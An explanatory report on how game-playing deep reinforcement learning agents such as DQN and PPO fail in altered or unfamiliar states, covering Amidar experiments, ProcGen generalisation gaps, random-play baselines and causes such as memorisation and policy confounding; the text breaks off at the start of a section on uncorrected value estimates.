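# How Game-Playing Reinforcement Learning Agents Fail in Unfamiliar States, and How to Explain This to Users

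## What the agent learns and what makes a state unfamiliar

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Deep reinforcement learning does this with a neural network, so the agent can work from raw input such as the pixels of a video game. These agents have learned to play dozens of Atari games, some of them better than skilled people, and later much more complex games such as StarCraft II.

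Game-playing agents can be skilled in a surprisingly narrow range of situations. An agent that easily clears a level may fail when one small feature of the board changes, even if a human player would hardly notice. Someone who relies on the agent needs to know where it will fail, and watching it play well is a poor way to find out. Explaining these failures starts with what the agent learns and the situations it learns in.

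### Amidar, and the vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Much of the work on this problem uses Amidar, a maze game that Konami released in 1982. The player moves around a grid of lines and scores by covering each line segment for the first time, while enemies patrol the same lines and kill the player on contact. Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, who were part of the explainable AI programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency, chose Amidar after spending a week playing 1980s video games and rating each for strategic interest (*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, 2021). Amidar was interesting enough, and existing algorithms already played it well.

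Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) built their own version of the game for the experiments in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. It has 88 line segments and five enemies, and touching an enemy ends the game. The agent has five movement actions and receives a reward of 1 whenever the score goes up and 0 otherwise. Nothing in the game is random. The player and the enemies always start in the same places, and the enemies follow fixed tracks at constant speed.

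The state is the complete situation in the game at one moment, including where the player and enemies are and which segments the player has filled. The agent sees only pixels, and a single frame doesn't show everything, such as which way an enemy is heading, so the usual input is the current frame plus the three before it. At each time step, the agent takes an action, the game moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward. The policy, written $\pi$, is the learned rule that picks an action in each state.

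What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the total reward from now until the game ends at step $T$, with later rewards counting for less:

$$R_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,t'-t}\, r_{t'}$$

Here $r_{t'}$ is the reward at step $t'$ and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a segment filled now adds 1 to the return, and one filled 100 steps from now adds about 0.37.

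This report distinguishes three quantities with similar names. The actual value of a state, $v_\pi(s)$, is the average return the agent will get if it follows its policy from there. The optimal value, $v^*(s)$, is the highest average return any policy could get from that state. The value estimate, $\hat v(s)$, is the agent's own prediction. The corresponding quantities for a state and a first action are $q_\pi(s,a)$, $q^*(s,a)$ and $\hat q(s,a)$.

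### Acting on values, or learning the actions directly

A deep Q-network, or DQN, learns values and derives its policy from them. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) introduced the method and tested it on seven Atari games, beating a human expert on three. The network takes in four frames and outputs an estimated value, $\hat q(s,a)$, for each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. Training moves each estimate towards one based on slightly more information, the reward actually received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, $r + \gamma \max_{a'} \hat q(s',a')$. An agent that always took the action with the highest estimate would learn little about the others, so during training it also takes random actions, at every step at first and at one step in ten after the first million frames.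 It stores recent experience in a replay memory and trains on random samples from it. The 2015 version, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) summarises, covered 49 games and computed the training targets with a frozen copy of the network that was updated at intervals.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy itself. The network puts out a probability for each action, the agent draws its action from those probabilities, and training makes an action more likely if it turned out better than expected. The measure of "better than expected" is the advantage, $\hat A$, an estimate of how much more return the action brought than the agent would normally get from that state. The most widely used method of this family is proximal policy optimization (PPO), from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. Repeated training on the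 same batch of play can push the policy much too far, and PPO guards against this by maximising the average of

$$\min\big(\rho \hat A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A\big)$$

where $\rho$ is the action's new probability divided by its old one. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, once a good action has become 20% more likely, the formula gives no further credit for raising it in that round. The next round starts with fresh play from the updated policy. PPO usually trains a value function as well, because it needs one to compute the advantage. So a PPO agent also has a value estimate, although it does not choose its actions by it.

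### Why a held-out test set is not enough

In most of machine learning, the standard way to check whether a model has learned something general is to train it on some of the examples and score it on the rest. This works because the examples exist before training starts and do not depend on the model.

A reinforcement learning agent produces its own training examples. In an example from Mnih and colleagues, if the best-looking action is to move left, samples from the left-hand side will dominate the training data, and if the best-looking action switches to the right, the data will switch too. If an Amidar agent has only ever moved around the top-left corner of the board, a researcher could hold back a tenth of its recorded states from training, test its predictions on them, and get an excellent score, since those states come from the same corner. Witty and colleagues object to held-out testing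 because it measures how well the agent uses its data but ignores how the agent collected them.

They add that the state space of any realistic task is so large that an agent in use is bound to meet new states. Amidar is much simpler, but its 88 segments, each filled or not, still allow $2^{88}$ patterns (about $3 \times 10^{26}$). Play from the fixed start could produce only some of these.

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) noted in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that researchers usually trained and tested agents in the same environments, which reveals little about generalisation. They introduced CoinRun, a game with computer-generated levels, so that researchers could train agents on one set of levels and test them on another. Agents overfitted even to surprisingly large sets of training levels.

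Witty and colleagues wanted a method that would work for a game with one fixed board. They do not use the training records. Instead, they treat the finished agent as a black box and classify the game's states by how play could lead to them. The method also suits evaluators who have access to the game and the agent but not to the agent's training history, as is likely for anyone who buys an agent from a vendor.

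### Three classes of state and three definitions

On-policy states are those that the agent's own policy reaches from the starting position used in training, with probability above a small threshold $\alpha$. Off-policy states are those that some other policy would reach but the agent's would not. Unreachable states are valid under the rules of the game, but no policy can reach them from that starting position.

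In Amidar the on-policy class is strikingly thin. The game has no randomness, so an agent that always takes its highest-valued action plays the same game every time, and its on-policy states form a single thread through the state space. A position that a human player has wandered into is off-policy. An opening position with one segment already filled is unreachable, because at the opening nobody has moved yet. A screen of random pixels falls into none of the classes, since it is not a state of Amidar at all, and nobody would expect an agent to handle it. (Researchers also use "off-policy" for algorithms such as DQN that learn from the stored play of earlier policies. That is a different use of the word.)

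*Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2026) still uses this distinction, counting a state as reachable if any policy has a non-zero chance of encountering it in training. One of the paper's test environments is a grid of four rooms. No action can move a doorway, so a layout with doorways in new places is unreachable however thoroughly the agent explores.

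Witty and colleagues define a kind of generalisation for each class. Each definition requires the agent's value estimate to be within $\delta$ of the actual value, and the actual value to be within $\beta$ of the optimum, where $\delta$ and $\beta$ are small positive numbers.

| Definition | Must hold for | Value accuracy | Near-optimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | every on-policy state | $\lvert \hat v(s) - v_\pi(s) \rvert < \delta$ | $v^*(s) - v_\pi(s) < \beta$ |
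| Interpolation | every off-policy state and every action | $\lvert \hat q(s,a) - q_\pi(s,a) \rvert < \delta$ | $q^*(s,a) - q_\pi(s,a) < \beta$ |
| Extrapolation | every unreachable state and every action | $\lvert \hat q(s,a) - q_\pi(s,a) \rvert < \delta$ | $q^*(s,a) - q_\pi(s,a) < \beta$ |

An example with invented numbers shows why two conditions are necessary. Suppose the best possible return from a state is 20 and both thresholds are 2. An agent that predicts 19 and gets 18.5 meets both conditions. An agent that predicts 18 and gets 3 meets neither, and this is the dangerous case because no one could tell from its prediction that it would do badly. An agent that predicts 3 and gets 3 plays just as badly but meets the accuracy condition, so a person who could read its prediction would know to step in.

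Taken literally, the definitions are very strict, since an agent fails if it does badly in a single state. They also refer to optimal values, which nobody knows for Amidar, so in their experiments Witty and colleagues measure the error of the value estimate and the reward the agent collects. Repetition is the weakest of the three definitions, and researchers check it when they test an agent in the environment it was trained in. According to Witty and colleagues, a large body of work had implicitly relied on repetition. They considered extrapolation possible, because a 2017 system by Kansky and colleagues had managed it with a suitable representation of the game. As of 2018, nobody had shown extrapolation for a deep agent learning from pixels.

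### A gridworld where a lookup table passes

Witty and colleagues illustrate the classes with a gridworld, a small board of cells. The agent starts in a fixed cell and has three moves: right, up-right and down-right. It gets a reward of 1 at the goal. Since every move goes right, the agent can never reach the corners above and below its start, or a pocket just behind a wall. The layout here follows those rules, but its cell positions are invented, and it assumes that a move into the wall or off the board ends the episode with no reward.

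```
x  x  o  o  o  o  o
x  o  o  o  o  o  o
S  P  P  P  P  P  G
x  o  o  #  o  o  o
x  x  o  #  x  o  o
```

S is the start, G is the goal and # is the wall. The agent has learned to go straight across, so the seven cells marked S, G or P are on-policy. The 19 cells marked o are off-policy, meaning the agent could reach them by choosing different moves. The seven cells marked x are unreachable.

Suppose the agent has no neural network and instead keeps a table with one entry for each cell and move. With enough exploration, it will try every move in every reachable cell, and its entries for those cells will converge on the optimal values. It then passes repetition and also passes interpolation, however small the thresholds. But it has not generalised, because each entry records what happened in one cell and has no bearing on any other.

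The x cells show this. Let all entries start at zero, let the table break ties by moving right, and let $\gamma = 0.9$. The goal is six moves from the leftmost column, so the best possible return from there is $0.9^5$, or about 0.59. In the top-left cell the table predicts 0, but this estimate is wrong, because two moves to the right bring the agent into cells with learned values, and it continues to the goal and collects 0.59. In the bottom-left cell the table also predicts 0, which is correct for the chosen move, but the agent plays badly. It moves right twice, ends up in front of the wall, and gets 0 when 0.59 was available. Either failure is enough to fail extrapolation, which is the only one of the three definitions that fits the ordinary judgement that a lookup table does not generalise. Weltevrede and colleagues make the same point when they note that a policy that completely overfits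 to the reachable states would show perfect "generalisation" to those states.

This argument depends on the grid being small enough for an agent to visit every cell. No agent will visit every reachable state of Amidar, so good play across its off-policy states would be real evidence of generalisation. However, an outside evaluator cannot tell which of those states the agent visited during training. Unreachable states avoid this problem because the agent cannot have visited them.

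Real networks can end up behaving much like the table. Druce and colleagues saw their Amidar agent's scores fall sharply on slightly altered boards, and they compared the agent to an actor who storms out of the room because the script says so and doesn't know what to do in a scene the script doesn't contain.

The three classes describe how a state can arise, not how strange it is. An unreachable state may differ from a familiar one by a single filled segment, and an off-policy state may look unlike anything the agent has met. Unreachable states are also not necessarily difficult, as the top-left corner of the grid shows. The unfamiliarity that matters to an operator depends on how far a state lies from the training distribution, which is the set of states the agent met in training and how often it met them.

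### Two kinds of uncertainty

Epistemic uncertainty comes from too little experience, so more experience would reduce it. More training doesn't reduce aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance in the game itself.

Standard Amidar has no randomness, but a variant could make each enemy turn at random at every junction. After a million games of this variant, the agent may have learned very precisely that a dash past an enemy at a certain crossing succeeds seven times in ten. Its value estimate is then as good as it can be, and the remaining uncertainty about whether the next dash will succeed is called aleatoric. If the board then gained a vertical line that the agent had never encountered, its estimate for the same dash might still be 0.7. The uncertainty about that estimate would be epistemic, because the agent has no relevant experience to base it on, and some thousands of games on the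 new board could change it a lot.

An operator should treat a gamble at known odds differently from one where the odds are themselves a guess, but the agent's value estimate is a single number that looks the same in both cases. *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) requires an agent to assign higher uncertainty to environments where it does not generalise, since no agent can generalise to every new environment.

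### The operator's question

Someone watching the agent play doesn't have this information by default. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Increasing User Trust in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Druce, Harradon and Tittle, 2021) describes an Amidar agent that did well only in conditions almost identical to its training, so its good play was evidence only of repetition. But the agent seemed to hide and wait for enemies to pass, or to dodge into a neighbouring level at the right moment, and an observer could easily conclude that it had learned tactics.

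In a later task from the same DARPA programme, a person defending a base in StarCraft II could command both groups of marines or hand one group to an agent. The designers deliberately made the agent helpful in some situations and harmful in others. An average score over many games is of little use to that person, who has to decide whether to trust the agent in the current state.

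## What happens when a familiar game is changed slightly

### The Amidar experiments of 2018

A researcher has to be able to edit the game to put an agent in a state it cannot have seen before. Witty and colleagues built Intervenidar, a version of Amidar, for this purpose. It plays almost exactly like the Atari original, but the user can move the player or an enemy, fill or add line segments, and change how the enemies behave. These edits change the game's underlying state, and the game draws the screen from that state. An edited board is therefore an ordinary picture of Amidar, and nobody chose it to make the agent fail. In an adversarial attack, by contrast, someone searches for a pattern of noise in the image that fools the network.

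The experiments used five changes, each made on its own before play began:

- remove between one and four enemies
- shift one enemy between 1 and 20 steps along its track
- add one vertical line segment at a random place
- fill between one and four segments that do not touch each other
- start the player at a random free spot, at least one tile away from any enemy

Because only one feature changes at a time, a drop in score can be traced to that feature. Off-policy states don't allow this because they usually differ from the agent's own play in several ways, but they need no special simulator. Witty and colleagues produced them in three ways. In "human starts", four people played 30 games each, and the agent took over from positions 100 to 900 steps into those games. In "agent swaps", it took over partway through a game played by a different trained agent. In the third method, the agent took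 10 or 20 random actions partway through its own game.

The main agent was a DQN with the standard improvements of the time, and its training score levelled off after about 50 million actions. In the paper's leading example, one segment was already filled when the game started. The agent had slightly less to do than usual, yet it collected about a tenth of its usual reward. Across the full set of tests, performance fell most when segments were filled or the player was moved. In those games the agent mostly stood still, and the game often ended before it had covered a single segment. *Extrapolation in Gridworld Markov-Decision Processes* (Charniak, 2020) describes the agent as never leaving its starting position because it keeps trying to move into a neighbouring wall.

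The agent predicted its returns poorly as well as playing badly. Witty and colleagues measured the value estimate error (VEE), the agent's value estimate minus the return it actually obtained. In the ordinary game, the errors were small and divided about equally between overestimates and underestimates. In off-policy and unreachable states, the agent always overestimated, and by the most where the reward was lowest. This is dangerous for an operator because the prediction is high when the agent plays badly. The failures were also worst in states whose internal features were far from those of the training states.

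To check whether the altered boards were simply harder, Witty and colleagues trained a separate agent on each kind. These agents earned 94% of the normal reward with an added segment, 90% with a moved player, 77% with filled segments and 74% with a shifted enemy, so the same kind of network can play these boards well if it trains on them. The exception was enemy removal, where the specially trained agent earned only 14%. Fewer enemies should make the game easier, so something else must have gone wrong, which makes enemy removal the weakest evidence of the five.

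They also tried three remedies borrowed from ordinary machine learning:

- **Longer training** slightly hurt. Versions of the agent saved earlier in training scored lower in the normal game but a little higher in the altered ones.
- **Smaller networks** helped somewhat. Halving the fully connected layers, which sit near the network's output, worked best.
- **More varied experience** helped most. An agent that began every training game with 50 random actions earned almost twice the reward from human starts and on all five kinds of altered board, and it beat the main agent in every condition.

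When an enemy was shifted, the agent with random openings performed nearly as well as the one trained specifically for that change. But a very low score remains low even when doubled, so an agent that kept a tenth of its reward after one segment was filled would now keep only a fifth.

### Is it only DQN?

Druce and colleagues found the same brittleness by accident. They were writing software to explain an Amidar agent's moves by working out what it would have done if, for example, a nearby enemy had not been there. The explanations made no sense. After a lot of debugging, they began to suspect the agent rather than the software, and found that it did not react consistently to such changes.

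To see whether other algorithms did better, they then compared DQN with PPO and, where resources allowed, with MuZero, a DeepMind algorithm that learns a model of the game and uses it to look ahead. The test environments included CoinRun, Amidar, StarCraft II, Pong and CartPole, a simple task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. All the algorithms did well in the environment they had trained in and poorly after changes to it, some of them subtle.

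The two comparisons with published figures favour PPO. After training on 10,000 variants of CoinRun, PPO generalised to 90% of new variants and DQN to 80%. In CartPole, the starting positions varied far more in the test than in training. PPO kept the pole up for the full 500 steps in 92% of tests and DQN in 82%, with MuZero in between. MuZero was the best of the three at surviving the first 50 steps, which was the furthest ahead it had been set to predict. Longer predictions needed too much computing power, and the researchers could not get MuZero to run on anything more complex than CartPole.

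These failures are much milder than the collapse in Amidar, but the tests were also easier. The CoinRun agents had trained on thousands of variants, and CartPole is a very simple control task. The results are some evidence that PPO learns more robust policies than DQN. They don't show that PPO would still play well after a small change to the only game it had trained on, and newer results suggest that it often would not.

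### Easier games, lower scores

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) addressed the concern about difficulty differently, by using mostly changes that make the game easier or should make no difference, and by having people play some of the same versions. Their tool, HackAtari, overwrites values in the emulated Atari console's memory during play. In Pong, for example, it freezes the opponent's paddle while the ball is travelling towards the agent, which does not disadvantage a player who watches the ball.

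Six deep agents played 17 games and 32 altered versions of them, with no further training on the altered versions. Four agents used DQN or a method derived from it, one used PPO, and one used IMPALA, a method built for training across many machines. The table gives scores for three of the agents and for people, first in the original game and then in the altered one.

| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | People |
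|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar: player becomes a paint roller | 867 → 71 | 1,052 → 271 | 1,215 → 205 | 115 → 360 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball turn red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Freeway: all cars stand still | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Kangaroo: no enemies or falling coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Pong: opponent freezes after its shot | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
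| Space Invaders: shields move three pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

Raw scores can mislead here, because a change may alter how many points are on offer. Blüml and colleagues therefore subtract the score of a player who presses buttons at random. If $M$ and $R$ are the agent's and the random player's scores in the original game, and $M'$ and $R'$ are their scores in the altered game, the performance change is

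$$\frac{(M' - R') - (M - R)}{\lvert M - R \rvert}$$

A value of −100% means the agent has fallen to the level of random play. In Amidar, the random player scores between 1 and 2 points in both versions, so PPO's change is −74% and the human players' is +218%. IMPALA lost the least of the deep agents, but it still lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15 games that people also played.

It is also hard to predict which change will break which agent, because an agent that copes with one change in appearance may fail on another. When the Amidar player was drawn as a paint roller, PPO lost three quarters of its score, but when the enemies were drawn as pigs, its score rose from 1,052 to 1,313. i-DQN, an improved DQN, kept most of its score with the paint roller (666 to 529) but lost nearly all of it with the pigs (666 to 70).

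Colour changes affected agents less when they worked from the objects on the screen rather than from the raw picture. In Boxing, turning the player red lowered the ordinary PPO agent's score from 99 to −1, while a PPO agent whose input masked out everything except the objects dropped only from 94 to 80. The masked agent still failed when the gameplay changed. In Freeway, its score fell from 33 to 0 when the cars were stopped.

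For the human results, 128 people recruited online each played one game. They practised for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original for 15 minutes and the altered version for 15 minutes. Average scores rose in 13 of the 15 games. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the change added police cars that constantly chase the player. In Ms. Pac-Man, the new maze reduced people's performance above random play by about 37%, compared with about 98% for PPO.

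The contrast between people and agents may be somewhat weaker than these results suggest. Blüml and colleagues picked the 15 versions for the human study partly because most agents did badly on them. Some of the other changes did no harm, and holding the enemy flyers still in StarGunner roughly quadrupled DQN's score. People always played the altered version last, so part of their improvement may be practice. The sample instruction screen for Freeway mentions that all the cars have stopped, a hint that no agent received. The people were also beginners, so an agent could still outscore them after its own score had dropped, as IMPALA did in Breakout with 76 points to their 10. But none of this explains why a PPO agent's score in Kangaroo falls from 13,525 to zero when the enemies are removed.

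### New levels and the random floor

Edited boards show that an agent is brittle, but they don't provide a standard way to compare methods, so researchers often use ProcGen, a set of 16 games introduced in 2020 by some of the people who made CoinRun. As in CoinRun, the levels are computer-generated, and the agent usually trains on 200 of them before playing new ones. The generalisation gap is the agent's average return on the training levels minus its average return on the new ones.

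The gap is still there in 2026, although newer methods can shrink it. Horsch, Engwegen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization*, trained a standard PPO agent alongside one whose network learns to ignore most of the picture. These are their average returns in five of the ten games they tested:

| Game | Standard PPO: training levels | Standard PPO: new levels | Newer method: training levels | Newer method: new levels |
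|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigFish | 9.73 | 2.35 | 26.51 | 21.61 |
| Dodgeball | 6.90 | 2.19 | 13.24 | 10.95 |
| StarPilot | 44.68 | 42.56 | 48.61 | 46.38 |
| Maze | 9.26 | 4.69 | 9.77 | 5.41 |
| Heist | 7.41 | 1.98 | 8.36 | 4.12 |

Ignoring most of the picture helps the agent a lot in BigFish and Dodgeball, but only a little in Maze, where it needs almost the whole picture to find its way.

A gap alone can be hard to interpret, because an agent that has learned nothing scores equally badly on both sets of levels and has a gap of about zero. In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) argues that researchers should also report a random floor, the return of a player who picks every action at random on the same levels. Keshari measured this floor for eight ProcGen games and compared it with the returns of PPO agents trained for 8 million steps.

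In the ProcGen game Miner, the same trained agents scored either well above or below random play on the same new levels, depending on how their actions were chosen. A PPO agent assigns a probability to each of ProcGen's 15 actions, and a tester can either draw from these probabilities, as in training, or always take the most probable action. The agents scored 5.93 when Keshari drew their actions and 0.60 when they always took the most probable one, compared with 1.17 for random play. The pattern held in all six training runs.

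This probably happens because the agent gets stuck. Suppose the policy slightly prefers right in one cell of a corridor, at 30% against 28% for left, and slightly prefers left in the next cell to the right. An agent that always takes the most probable action will move back and forth between the two cells until time runs out. An agent that samples its actions from the policy's probabilities will soon take a different action and may reach the goal, and even a random player gets out eventually.

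Charniak saw such loops in 2020 in a small gridworld, where the test games put the reward somewhere it had never been during training. Agents that always took the action with the highest estimated value finished 5% to 9% of the test games. Policy-gradient agents, which sampled their actions from a probability distribution, finished 18% to 28%. The two groups also used different learning algorithms, so the gap may not be due only to how they chose actions. But Charniak found that the value-based agent did much better when it chose with some randomness.

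Keshari also considered whether duplicate buttons could explain the low score. Several of the 15 buttons do the same thing in Miner, including three that move the player left. If each of those three has a probability of 15% and "down" has 25%, the top single action is "down", even though moving left has a total probability of 45%. Keshari added up the probabilities of equivalent buttons before picking the top action. This changed the kind of move on 38% of steps, but the agent still scored below random play. The result is consistent with the agent getting stuck, but doesn't prove it.

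Taking the top action isn't always worse than drawing one. In FruitBot it scored 25.79, against 22.89 for drawn actions, so no simple correction converts one kind of result into the other. Keshari also checked the code behind 11 earlier ProcGen projects that tested agents on new levels. All of them drew the actions of their policy-gradient agents, and nine did so without an explicit setting at the point where the test runs. If someone deploys such an agent with the top-action rule because it looks more decisive or repeatable, the published score may be a poor guide to how the agent will behave.

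In Heist, an agent gets 10 points for completing a level and nothing otherwise. Even with scoring this clear, its results need to be compared with random play. When the agent's actions were sampled from its policy, it completed about 29% of new levels, while random play completed about 32%. In a somewhat different setup, agents trained for 25 million steps scored 6.94 on the training levels, where random play scored 3.54, but only 3.00 on new levels, where random play scored 3.15. What they learned on the training levels gave them no measurable advantage on new ones.

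Compared with that floor, the standard PPO agent's score of 1.98 on new Heist levels in Horsch and colleagues' study was probably no better than random, and the newer method's 4.12 was a modest success. The comparison is rough because the two groups tested their agents differently. Keshari's study also covered only one algorithm and half of the ProcGen games, with mostly short training.

### Has training on many games helped?

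Within a single game, more varied training helps, as the random openings in Amidar showed. Many researchers now go further and train one agent on many games. *Conflict-Aware Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation in Aligned Action Spaces for Cross-Game Generalization* (2026) sorts these agents into three families. Some learn by imitating large collections of recorded play. Some are general vision-language models, which handle both pictures and text and can play from instructions without further training. Others are vision-language models trained further on rewards from the game.

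*NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) describes a large example of the first family, an agent trained on 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games. To test whether this broad training helped in a new game, the researchers left one game out, then trained the agent on a limited amount of play from it and compared it with a network trained on that play alone. The broadly trained agent's success rate was 10% higher in relative terms on average, and up to 52% higher on some kinds of task when there was little data. Before this extra training, the agent did about as well in games with newly generated levels as in games with fixed layouts that it might have memorised. This is encouraging, because an agent that had only memorised its games should do worse on new levels. But each task had only five attempts, so a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed.

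*Odysseus* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a version of PPO to train a vision-language model on Super Mario Land. The trained model got about six times as far as it had before training, and it also improved in settings it had not trained on, both within the game and in related games. *Game-TARS* (2025) also tests its agent on games it was not trained on, including browser games.

Training one network on many games at once can also make it play worse. *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) reports a large drop in performance for UniZero, an earlier Atari agent. The paper introduces ScaleZero, which is meant to fix this, and compares it with agents that each learned one game. This comparison tests whether one network can play many games well, but not whether it can still play them well after they are changed.

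Broad training has made agents better at games and levels they have not seen, but it is still unclear whether it has made them less fragile in games they already know. The studies of broad training report success on new games or levels, or on the training games themselves, whereas Witty and colleagues and Blüml and colleagues changed one thing in a game the agent had mastered. An agent could do well on new games on average and still fail when the paddle in a familiar game turns red.

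## Why policies fail outside their training distribution

Several faults can cause the same collapse in performance. An agent may have memorised its moves, come to rely on a cue that works only along its usual route, or learned to pursue something its designers didn't want. It can also have more than one of these faults. The obvious remedy, more varied training, helped in Amidar, but it works much better against some of these faults than others.

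### Memorised responses

The enemies in standard Amidar never react to the player, so Witty and colleagues could reproduce their movements with a lookup table of their positions at each moment. Because the game always starts the same way, a person could clear the board without looking at the screen, by pressing a fixed series of buttons at the right times. A network can link each screen to a button that worked there and earn the same reward as if it had learned that enemies are dangerous and that unfilled segments are worth points.

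Druce and colleagues concluded that their agent had memorised responses and had learned no general rule for judging its choices. The evidence is indirect, since nobody read the memorised responses out of the network. It consists of the collapse and the link between failure and distance from the training states. Witty and colleagues point out that a network could also fail by treating two different situations as the same, but their measurements suggest that this one failed to recognise the altered boards.

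Narrow training experience causes failures even in agents without a neural network. Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023), in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on a 5-by-5 grid and stored their value estimates in a table, so the failures could not come from how a network processes images. In training, the agent always started in the same corner, earned 2 points for reaching a neighbouring corner, and lost 0.04 points for any other move. The test changed only the starting corner.

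One agent explored in the usual way, by making a random move now and then. It soon mastered the training task, but it did badly from the new corner, and its results varied widely between runs. Another agent always chose the action with the highest value of

$$\hat q(s,a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N(s,a)}}$$

where $t$ is the number of steps so far, $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the agent has tried that action in that state, and $c$ sets how much the second term counts. That term is large for actions the agent has rarely tried, so the agent keeps returning to neglected parts of the grid. It solved the training task too, and it reliably found the best route from the new corner. Anyone who looked only at the final training scores would have thought the two agents equally good.

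Varied experience directly fixes this fault, as long as the agent can reach the states that matter. In Amidar it can't reach them all, so the extra experience helps only if it leads the network to learn a rule that also works on new boards.

### Cues that hold only on the usual route

When Druce and colleagues removed one enemy from Amidar, their agent played significantly worse, and it got worse still as they removed more. They inferred that the agent was using the enemies as a signal for how to act. This inference is tentative but plausible. When enemies move on a fixed schedule, an agent can use them to track how far the game has progressed, which is enough to choose its next move if the game always unfolds in the same way. Enemy removal was also the one change that Witty and colleagues' specially trained agent could not handle.

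In *Bad Habits*, Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) describe a general way such cues arise, which they call policy confounding. The agent's own behaviour creates a correlation, and the network comes to rely on it. Their main example is a small maze with a green goal and a purple goal at the far end. At the start, the agent sees a green or purple signal that indicates the right goal. The reward is +1 for reaching the right goal, −1 for reaching the wrong one, and −0.1 for every step. The signal disappears after the first cell, but the agent can remember what it has seen.

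Early in training, the agent needs to remember the signal to choose the right goal. Once trained, it goes up after a green signal and down after a purple one, then follows a separate path to each goal. Its location then shows which signal it received, so it can forget the signal and still score perfectly. To test the agent, Suau and colleagues added a patch of ice that makes it slip from one path to the other. An agent that has seen green slips onto the purple path and heads for the purple goal. The ice only moves the agent to places it could have reached in the original maze.

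The formal definition compares arriving somewhere with being put there. Let $\Phi(s)$ be the part of the state that the network pays attention to, in this case the location. The policy $\pi$ confounds this representation if, for some state and action,

$$R^\pi(\Phi(s),a) \neq R^\pi(\mathrm{do}(\Phi(s)),a)$$

or if the same mismatch appears in the states that follow. The left side is the reward when the agent gets to that location by its own policy. The right side is the reward when someone sets the location by hand and lets everything the network ignores vary. At the green goal the left side is always +1, while the right side can be +1 or −1, depending on the signal. Researchers who move the player in Amidar are carrying out this kind of intervention.

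The PPO agents' scores on the icy version of this maze rose early in training, then fell as the agents settled on fixed routes. DQN agents continued to do well on both versions long after they had found the best policy, because their replay memory of 100,000 experiences still contained experiences from earlier, more varied policies. When Suau and colleagues cut the memory to 10,000 experiences, the DQN agents also got worse on the ice.

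PPO was more robust than DQN in the comparisons by Druce and colleagues, but those experiments tested new levels and new starting positions, whereas the ice tests whether the agent still remembers routes it has stopped using. DQN's advantage on the ice lasts only while its replay memory holds early experience. A standard replay memory discards the oldest experience first, so a long training run on Amidar will eventually replace the early, clumsy games with near-copies of the final one. Neither algorithm is therefore the safe choice in general.

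Adding random actions sometimes stops an agent from relying on a false cue. PPO stopped losing its skill on the ice when 20% of its actions were replaced with random ones. The same kind of noise was not enough in Key2Door, another task from the same study, where the agent picks up a key near one end of a corridor and opens a door at the other. In training, the agent always has the key by the time it is far along the corridor, so it learns to treat its location as proof that it has the key. If it starts near the door, it goes straight to it without the key.

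*Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) proposes weighting each move in training by its advantage rather than its return, a remedy that doesn't rely on more varied play. Suppose the network uses only the agent's location, and the agent has the key on 99 of 100 visits to the cell before the door. Moving right then gives a return of 1 on those 99 visits and 0 on the other. If training weights each move by its return, every success makes "move right" more likely and the failure has no effect. The advantage subtracts the average return at that location, which is 0.99, so each success has a weight of +0.01 and the failure has a weight of −0.99. The one failure now weighs as much as the 99 successes together, which gives the network a strong training signal to take the key into account.

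In three simple environments, agents coped with being pushed off their usual route when trained with the advantage but not when trained with plain action values. Using the advantage can only be part of the answer, because PPO normally does so already and the PPO agents in the icy maze still formed bad habits. Suau found that details such as the number of samples in each update make a considerable difference. The advantage has nothing to amplify when a batch of experience contains no failures.

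False cues also help explain why training in more reachable states can improve play in unreachable ones. *Explore-Go* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2024) uses a cross-shaped grid with the goal in the centre. Each of four training tasks starts the agent on a different arm and has its own background colour, so along the best routes the agent can choose its direction from the colour alone. A standard PPO agent failed when the background had a new colour, which no action in training could have produced. Another PPO agent explored for a random number of steps at the start of each training episode, so it saw every colour on every arm. This agent learned to find the goal against new colours too.

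Weltevrede and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could still learn a rule that fails on unseen states. But their example shows that new experience helps with this fault only if it breaks the correlation the agent relies on. A million more games of Amidar with the same enemy timetable would leave that correlation intact.

### Value estimates that nothing corrects

The way DQN learns may partly explain why the agent of Witty and colleagues always overestimated its return in unfamiliar Amidar states.

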